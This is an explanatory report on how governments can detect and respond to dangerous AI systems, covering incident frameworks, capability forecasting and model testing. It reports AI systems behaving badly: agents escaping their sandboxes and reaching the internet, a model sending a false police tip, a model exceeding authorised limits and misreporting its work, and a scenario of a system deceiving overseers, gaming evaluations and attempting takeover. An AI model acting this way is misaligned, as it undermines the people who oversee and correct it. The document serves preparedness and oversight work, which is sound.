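# What makes a dangerous AI system hard for governments to detect and respond to

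## What detection and response involve, and the factors that make them hard

Emergency preparedness for artificial intelligence (AI) is the work a government does in advance so that it can learn of a threat from an AI system and act while action still helps. Governments already prepare this way for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, where the form and date of the next emergency are also unknown. Comparing AI with pandemics is useful partly because it shows how they differ. Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, points out in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that scientists understand biological agents far better than they understand advanced AI systems, and that regulation confines dangerous biological research to verified facilities. Pandemics also all come from pathogens, while AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to a system that its own makers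 cannot control. Private technology companies (developers, from here on) train the most capable systems, and much of the information a government would need about those systems starts out with them.

### Basic terms

A model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) add that a thief may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Their paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, provides the framework for much of what follows.

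An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions with little supervision, such as reading email, browsing the web, and writing and running code. The best-known case of agents going wrong happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had given hundreds of agents evaluations (structured tests) of their hacking skill. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the others. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible as set. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided the work and got onto the internet, and many of them reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for anything that would help with the tests.

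The public could not see any of this while it was happening. The same is true of internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it publicly. Outside customers aren't using the model, so they can't notice odd behavior.

In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition for events of the Hugging Face type. They were the standards agency NIST, through its AI testing centre CAISSI (earlier CAISI, and first the US AI Safety Institute), the National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports it, a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the means of human oversight. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write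 AI; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces this to a recent executive order.)

The agencies' definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting commands in the text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so the definition excludes them. A developer with the agent's logs can tell the two cases apart, but a victim often cannot, since the intrusion may look the same either way. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security-company executive, treats the exclusion as a blind spot.

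Loss of control is a graver condition, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Sources disagree about how grave it must be to qualify. A United Nations scientific panel used roughly the definition above, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 adds the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this stricter definition because it reserves the term for catastrophes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the July events at OpenAI as a significant loss of control. Whether they meet the stricter definition depends on what counts as "extremely costly", so an official deciding that week whether an emergency had begun could have reached either conclusion.

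### From a warning sign to an intervention

Wasil and colleagues divide the government's job into three tasks: detection, escalation and response. Officials detect a threat when they receive information about it. They escalate it when they recognise that the information describes a threat and pass it to people senior enough to act. The government responds when it intervenes in time and with some effect. A later task can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, which the paper illustrates with the American arrangements of 2024.

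Under the executive order then in force, developers of certain powerful models had to report the results of their safety tests. A developer that discovered an alarming ability partway through training, outside any formal test, did not have to tell anyone. Even if the news reached Washington, the staffer who received it might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why a system that is good at AI research is a national security matter. If the official did see it, Wasil argues in his article on pandemics, the government would probably improvise, because the order told agencies to test models but did not specify what should follow from a bad result.

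Other researchers divide the sequence slightly differently. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) go from detection to escalation to containment, and find no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher, whose steps follow NIST's older guidance on computer security incidents, puts verification between detection and response, and recovery at the end. In the three-part scheme, verification is part of escalation, but it adds its own delay because officials are unlikely to shut down a data centre on one unconfirmed tip.

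### Five variables

In a footnote, Wasil and colleagues give five examples of variables that affect how hard these tasks are. They phrase the variables as questions and mostly don't say which answers would make the tasks harder, so the effects described below are partly inference.

The first factor is the system's capabilities, how they compare with the previous generation's, and how well anyone understands the new ones. If a new model improves about as much as earlier trends suggested, officials can rely on existing tests and on experience with its predecessor. Both are poor guides after a capability jump, meaning a gain well beyond the earlier trend.

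Developer factors include who is building the system, the company's safety culture, and the pressures it is under. The developer usually runs the earliest evaluations, so its culture affects how soon anyone looks for problems, and its incentives affect whether anyone outside the company learns what was found.

Societal factors cover how people perceive AI, what they use it for, and how widely they have deployed it. These factors probably both help and hinder governments. When a model has millions of users, somebody is more likely to notice strange behaviour, but the more businesses depend on it, the more disruptive it is to switch off.

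Government threat awareness includes what officials know, what they have prepared, and what legal authority they hold. It most directly affects escalation, which requires someone to recognize why a report matters, and response, which requires someone with the power to act.

Unlike the previous four, the fifth variable, how the threat unfolds, describes the emergency itself. For a government, the most important parts are where the earliest signs appear and how long the danger takes to pass the point where intervention stops working.

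### Three scenarios

Wasil and colleagues then put the variables to work in three invented emergencies.

The first concerns AI-accelerated research. A developer builds a system that is very good at AI research and sets it to improve its successors. Evaluations show that the system can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find weaknesses in the software that contains it. It can also tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so good behaviour in later tests is weak evidence that it is safe. The safety team asks to slow down, but the leadership refuses because it fears that a less careful rival will reach the same capabilities first. A few days to a few months later, the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the controls meant to hold it. It uses the trust it has earned to obtain more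 computing power and eventually attempts a takeover. A few worried employees could have warned the government, but they did not know whom to contact or what would make officials take them seriously.

The theft scenario starts from the same system. The developer wants to pause for at least a few months to work out safeguards, and is ready to ask the government to step in if it finds none. Before that happens, a foreign state obtains the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The developer had restricted access to the weights and had outsiders test its security from time to time, but these measures were not enough to stop a state. American intelligence agencies had already picked up signs that foreign actors knew of the system and might be planning to steal it.

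The remaining scenario concerns biological weapons. A developer plans to publish a model's weights. Its tests show dangerous capabilities, so its engineers add safeguards to stop the model from answering questions about such weapons. Some of its scientists warn that they cannot rule out a new technique that would defeat the safeguards. Others reply that the safeguards are robust and that open release would help defence more than attack, and the executives side with them. Within a few months of release, someone finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards. The model then reduces the skill and money needed to make a weapon, helps buyers evade the screening of materials, and makes the resulting agents more lethal.

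| | AI-accelerated research | Stolen weights | Publicly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Earlier generation sped up AI research 2–3 times; the new one, about 10 times | Same | Can develop new biological weapons and help people make them |
| Developer | Knows of the danger; wants above all to stay ahead | Entered as the same, yet plans to pause | Thinks the danger overblown; committed to open release |
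| Society | Enthusiasm; over 500 million active users of chatbots and agents | Same | No entry |
| Government awareness | Focus on misuse and on China; loss of control a low priority | Same | Many briefings and specialist testers; little idea how to intervene |
| First warning signs | Inside the developer | Among foreign actors, where intelligence agencies look | Inside the developer |

The research and theft scenarios share four entries, and the theft scenario adds a description of the developer's security and its limited contacts with the intelligence agencies. The scenarios are less alike than the shared entries suggest, because the developer factors differ despite having the same heading. One company's leadership refuses to slow down, while the other company stops voluntarily. This difference determines how much help a government can expect from the people closest to the system.

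The biological scenario combines a more dismissive developer, a different danger, and a much better informed government. The US testing institute has about 20 scientists working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, about 50 staff at its British counterpart work with them, and national security officials have been briefed. The emergency still happens. Officials understand the type of threat but have no worked-out way to intervene before the developer publishes the weights, after which nobody can take them back. If the scenario is a fair guide, awareness helps governments detect and escalate a threat but does little to help them respond unless someone has turned it into a plan and a legal power.

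In two of the three scenarios, the developer's employees are among the first to see the signs. Deception and resistance to shutdown, both prominent in the research scenario, are also among the indicators listed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Whoever operates and monitors the system would normally see them first. In the third scenario, the theft, the useful signs are foreign interest and foreign planning, which an intelligence agency is better placed to find than a safety team, and they are useful only before the theft takes place.

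### Adding up the delays

The three-part chain says what has to happen and leaves out how fast. The following test is not from Wasil and colleagues or from any of the other frameworks; it is a simple sum, offered here as an aid to judgement. Start the clock when the first observable sign of a threat appears. Four delays follow:

- noticing: until someone, anywhere, sees the sign for what it is
- notifying: until that person's information reaches the government
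- escalating: until it reaches an official with authority to act, verification included
- acting: until an intervention takes effect

The window is the time from the same first sign to the point at which intervention no longer works. A government is in a position to cope only if

noticing + notifying + escalating + acting < window

The delays add up, so a government that is fast at one step can still respond too late if it is slow at another. Suppose the window in the research scenario is 30 days, within the paper's range of a few days to a few months. A government that relied only on monthly interviews with a developer's staff, one of the paper's proposals, could use up the whole window before it heard anything, and even an immediate response would then be too late. A warning that an official dismisses counts as an unlimited delay.

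The incidents of 2026 provide some real values for the early terms. Intruding agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, six to eight days later. On July 18, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. TechRadar reports that no one noticed for 72 days, and Anthropic published the episode on October 9, according to KSAT's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). TechRadar also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach its Gemini model committed in May. In Canada, KSAT reports, agents tried to break into the website of the national library and archives on May 28 and June 9. The government received a report on September 28, 123 and 111 days after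 the attempts, from Transluce, an outside research lab that did not confidently attribute them to any developer.

These figures may overstate the delay in an emergency. The police site marked the false tip as spam and the Canadian attempts apparently failed, so nobody faced a deadline, and news of a visible catastrophe would presumably travel faster. The figures may also understate the delay, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually caught. In its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions and warns that much more severe ones may have gone unreported or uncaught. It adds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 had operators used it. This suggests that, at least for agents of early 2026, how quickly incidents are noticed depends heavily on whether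 anyone is monitoring the agents.

Reporting laws can shorten a different part of the delay, the time taken to notify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as setting reporting deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Such deadlines would not have shortened the 72 days in which nobody knew of the Philadelphia tip.

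The right-hand side of the inequality, the time available to respond, is the harder side to estimate. Wasil and colleagues think the federal government may have only "days or weeks" to carry out an effective response. Gruetzemacher allows that some incidents could move too fast for humans to make decisions, and participants in a NIST workshop gave a similar warning about agent failures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) instead says that loss of control would probably build up gradually before it became sudden. All of these are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the time available.

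They may also be compatible. If trouble accumulates slowly and ends fast, a government has a long time to respond if it starts at the first ambiguous signs, but very little if it waits for proof. When only minutes are available, people cannot relay messages fast enough, and only measures that trigger automatically would work, such as the circuit-breakers Gruetzemacher proposes for accidental failures. For stolen or published weights, the time to respond ends when the weights are copied, which is why Wasil and colleagues replace the heading "response" with "prevention" in both scenarios.

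### Limits of the method

Wasil and colleagues chose their scenarios for plausibility and decline to estimate how likely they are. They say the details of their takeover scenario seem quite unlikely. The scenarios rest on five assumptions: AI could speed up its own development, it could acquire dangerous capabilities, it could become goal-directed, its capabilities could outpace methods of control, and developers may fail to determine what goals their agents pursue. If all five are false, some of the threats become considerably less likely. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the last two, since agents breached limits that their operators had set, but they are weak evidence for the runaway research at the centre of the first scenario.

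Wasil and colleagues give the variables no scale or weights, so an official cannot use the framework to judge whether a cautious developer makes up for an unprepared agency, or how much worse a large capability jump is than a small one. The scenarios do not settle these questions either, because their outcomes are invented. The variables are more useful as a checklist of questions to ask, with the delays as a rough check on the answers.

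The framework is also American throughout. For the research scenario, it recommends halting the system's development and securing its weights within the first 48 hours, which requires authority over the company. Governments elsewhere may have to wait for a notice from abroad and then ask for cooperation. When the Canadian government looked into the attempts on its archives website, it had Transluce's report, which did not identify a culprit with confidence, and an initial briefing from OpenAI, a San Francisco company.

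## Judging how far a new system exceeds earlier ones

Governments mostly base their preparations for new AI systems on what they know about earlier ones. Testers write tasks that are hard for current models, engineers build safeguards against tricks that current models can carry out, and planners set deadlines based on the recent pace of change. If a new system is far more capable than its predecessors, the tests may be too easy to show what it can do, it may defeat safeguards that worked on earlier systems, and the danger may arrive before the deadlines.

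In the research scenario, the new system speeds up AI research tenfold, where the older one sped it up two- or threefold. If a government inspects the developer once a month, two to three months' worth of ordinary progress happens between visits with the older system, and ten months' worth with the new one. Unless somebody had measured the jump, inspectors would not know that they needed to come every six to nine days to see as little change between visits as before.

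Wasil and colleagues want a government unit to forecast capabilities that matter for security, and suggest that developers might have to report what capabilities they expect their models to have. Such forecasts are useful mainly if someone later checks them against the finished system.

### Baseline, forecast, measurement, comparison

The check takes four steps:

1. Fix the baseline: choose the measure, the earlier models and the starting date before seeing the new results.
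2. Extend the baseline's trend to the date of the new system.
3. Test the new system on the same tasks and under the same conditions as its predecessors.
4. Compare its score with the forecast.

For a measure that grows by doubling, suppose the last baseline model scored H₀ and scores double every D months. Then

forecast after t months = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

months ahead of trend = D × log₂(measured score ÷ forecast)

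If scores double every eight months, a system that scores twice the forecast is eight months ahead, and one that scores four times the forecast is 16 months ahead. Officials can compare a lead in months with the time it takes to build a new safeguard, which they cannot do with a raw test score. Choosing the baseline needs the most care, because an analyst who does so after seeing the results can make the same system look ordinary or alarming.

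### UK AISI's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied roughly this procedure to hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. In each task, a model had to find and exploit a security weakness in a self-contained target. The institute labelled each task with the time a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

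A model's score is its 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the institute expects it to succeed four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task to keep results comparable over time.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counted from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two rates soon diverge:

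| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 16-minute horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 94 minutes |

A plan built on the first rate is therefore wrong by a factor of two after one year and by more than four after two. A capability that the planner expected in twelve months arrives in about seven.

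The 4.7-month figure is based on few models, but it does not depend heavily on any one of them. When the institute left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 months (7.6-fold yearly growth) and 5.0 months (5.3-fold). Its analysis of METR's separate data on software tasks gave 4.2 months, and both results are well below 8 months.

Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could not say by how much, because the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon, so the third step of the procedure no longer worked. According to an article reposted on longform.social,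 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

The token limit also means the scores probably understate how far a new model exceeds an old one when an attacker can pay for more computing. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens. In its larger simulations, UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit, and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that.

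Those larger simulations, called cyber ranges, require a whole attack instead of a single break-in. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute received later, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

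Ten attempts are too few to rank one model above another when the difference is six finishes to three. There is stronger evidence that models can now finish at all. But the networks were small and had no active defence, and the attacker started with access, so the results do not establish that either model could break into a well-defended company.

The newer version had the same name as the old one, so an official who keeps a list of products and reassesses the risk at each launch would have missed the improvement. An official who trusted an evaluation of the earlier version would have missed it too.

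### METR's time horizon

The institute's measure is a narrower relative of METR's, which has become the most widely quoted yardstick of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

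probability of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a reflects the model's general ability and b how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, t = e^(a/b). The curve crosses 80% at a shorter length, t = e^((a − 1.39)/b), so requiring more reliability always shortens the horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, so the figure does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to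 the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The best models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

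METR fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half, which requires long tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. When a model solves nearly everything, many curves fit the results about equally well but cross 50% at very different lengths, so a few faulty tasks could move the estimate by hours. Globaia, a site that turns published AI data into charts, gives roughly 17 hours for April 2026. A planner should read that as "probably more than 16 hours" and should not calculate a growth rate from it.

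METR also needs time to evaluate a model, typically at least one to two weeks. In May, three recent models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon. If a government had 30 days to act, as in the example in the previous section, waiting for this one measurement would take between a quarter and half of that time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports METR's newer evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none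 of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether the jumps are real

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI abilities appear suddenly or only seem to. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei, then at Google, described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had but smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring produced many of these leaps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score shows no progress for a long time while a model steadily makes fewer mistakes, and then it rises sharply.

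For example, suppose a model must pass all 32 steps of an attack and, for simplicity, has the same chance of success at each. With a 90% chance per step, it completes about 3% of its attempts, and with a 98% chance, it completes about 52%. A tester who counts completed attacks therefore sees a much larger improvement than one who measures success per step, which rises by eight percentage points.

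Both testers are right, and a government needs both numbers. The victim is harmed by the completed attack, so the leap has real consequences even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The score for individual steps is the better early warning because it rises first. UK AISI reports both the average number of steps completed on its range and the number of full completions, so it can see progress before any model finishes.

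The time horizon can distort a comparison in a similar way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a baseline includes models whose horizons were rising through this range, its trend will overstate how fast their ability grew. A later model that only keeps to that trend may then have improved more than its predecessors did.

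Another objection is that the benchmark tasks leave out parts of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He writes that the length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on its index of general capability.

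How much this can reassure a government depends on the threat. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so hacking resembles the easily checked tasks on which progress is fastest. Building a much stronger successor also requires judgement about which research ideas to pursue, and there the gap between benchmarks and real work is a reason to expect slower progress than the charts suggest.

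The size of a jump also varies by skill within a single release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, beside those of Fable 5.1. The score on a coding benchmark rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, while the score on a test with a simulated two-armed robot more than doubled, from 27.6% to 64.9%. Officials who had asked only about coding would have seen a solid improvement but missed the larger gain in robot control.

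### What the trend since 2024 allows a planner to forecast

Epoch's index is the best available check on whether general progress is steady, because it combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. The units are arbitrary because, as Globaia explains, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

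Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it describes figures from before 2023 as highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

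Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks the pattern more formally by fitting several curves to four measures of progress and comparing how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up, and two straight lines, one before the change and one after, predict them best. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break. Even so, a government can plan around a trend that stays straight for a year and a half.

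GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 points. At 15 points a year, the best model in November 2026 should score about 169. Globaia gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 5 points above the forecast, or four months ahead of the trend. That is not much more than the uncertainty in one score, since Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, runs from about 152 to 158. A planner who had kept the rate from before 2024 would have forecast 160 and missed by 14 points, about 9 of them because the rate was outdated and 5 because Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend.

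The estimates for Mythos Preview show how badly a short baseline can mislead. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, estimates from Anthropic's chart that scores rose about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. Earlier models took about six months to gain as much. Anthropic estimated that progress became 1.86 times faster if the change of pace came at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times faster if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6.

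The second figure depends almost entirely on one new model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. Mythos Preview seems to have been a real jump, possibly because it was larger, but it seems to be weak evidence of how quickly later models improved.

By autumn the evidence for a faster pace was better, but much of it was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, with access to scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview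 and no other change of pace. That explanation does not fit the scores of the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The estimate still depends on the baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure is nearer the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, but too low if the rivals' earlier models fitted the benchmarks unusually well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which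 would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle these questions.

Globaia reports that three months before this result, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. The index's steady trend since 2024 supports forecasts a few months ahead, but it is much weaker support for assuming that the slope will stay the same.

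METR's data fit two forecasts of how the faster pace will continue. If the speed-up happened once and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain also speeds up the next, because better models do more of the research, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, and possibly far more. Officials can decide in advance which scores would distinguish the two. A constant pace adds about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. Several models in a row scoring further and further above that line would be evidence that each gain is speeding up the next. A single high score would not be enough, because later scores can return to the old trend, as Opus 4.7's did.

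## Testing a system before and after release

Officials who want to compare a new system with its predecessors need test scores for it, ideally before its release. A government can usually test the system itself only if the developer gives its testers access. The testers must choose which version to test, whether to leave its safeguards on, and how long to let it attempt each task. Those choices can make the same model look harmless or dangerous.

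### Who tests, and on what terms

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023. By its first trends report, in December 2025, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a government press release from the same month, calls UK AISI's testing team the biggest at any government-backed AI body.

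UK AISI gets access to models through agreements with companies, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Cooperative companies can give the institute a model before release, or a version with its protections switched off, but they can presumably stop unless a law compels them to continue.

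UK AISI can test models with published weights without the developer's cooperation. It found that two of these open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap gives officials a rough idea of how soon a skill they find in a closed model could be available to anyone, although the institute cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability on the same schedule.

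In the United States, CAISI has worked with the national laboratories on tests that use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. A post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this work under CAISI's older name. The work builds on a 2024 memorandum between the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET attributes CAISI's access to "relationships" with companies, the same term it uses for private testers such as METR.

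The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That year they examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### Which version, and when

Testing an early version gives a government the most time to act, but later training may add abilities that the early version lacked. Testing the released version shows what customers can use. By then, however, the developer's staff may have used the model for some time, and if the weights are public, a bad result comes too late for the developer to withdraw the model.

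Testing before release can therefore come after the developer has started using the system. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes UK AISI's warning that harm may come from agents working "in an internal research or privileged-access setting". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, lists a new step in which a model must pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developer intends, before the company uses it internally. A government that tests shortly before release has to rely on the developer for that earlier check.

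It would also miss models that never reach the market. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model had problems staying within authorised limits and accurately telling users what work it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The cancellation protected customers, but a company could still be using a withheld model internally, and someone could steal its weights.

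Test results from a pre-release version may not fully apply to the released product. When UK AISI published alarming results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. The model had already been on sale for two weeks, so the testing gave the public no warning before release, although officials may have known the results earlier.

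### Safeguards on or off

Testers learn what a model can do, and what it attempts when nothing blocks it, by testing it with the safeguards off. They need to test with the safeguards on to estimate how much of that an ordinary user could obtain, but this test misses what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way past the protections. The safeguards-off result is the relevant one for the theft scenario described earlier, while a government assessing a public chatbot needs both.

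The result of a test with safeguards on also depends on how skilled the testers are at bypassing them. If the testers fail, they have shown only that the safeguards withstood the methods they tried. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists bypass attempts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But in February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced general-purpose bypasses against the best-defended systems then available.

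Open models are also difficult to test because users can retrain them. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on biological models whose makers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily last through further training. A tester who examines only the published version could therefore judge a model safe and miss what it can do after retraining.

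### Time, computing power and classified knowledge

UK AISI's hardest hacking test shows how much the allowance of time and computing power matters. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find. In Zero Energy they planted none, and the model had to devise its own way to take control of the research systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off:

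| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A tester who stopped every attempt after 24 hours would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is 29 times the limit UK AISI sets for its shorter tasks.

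The computing was cheap, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at the median price. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. A testing body in this position is more likely to run short of hard tests than of money for computing.

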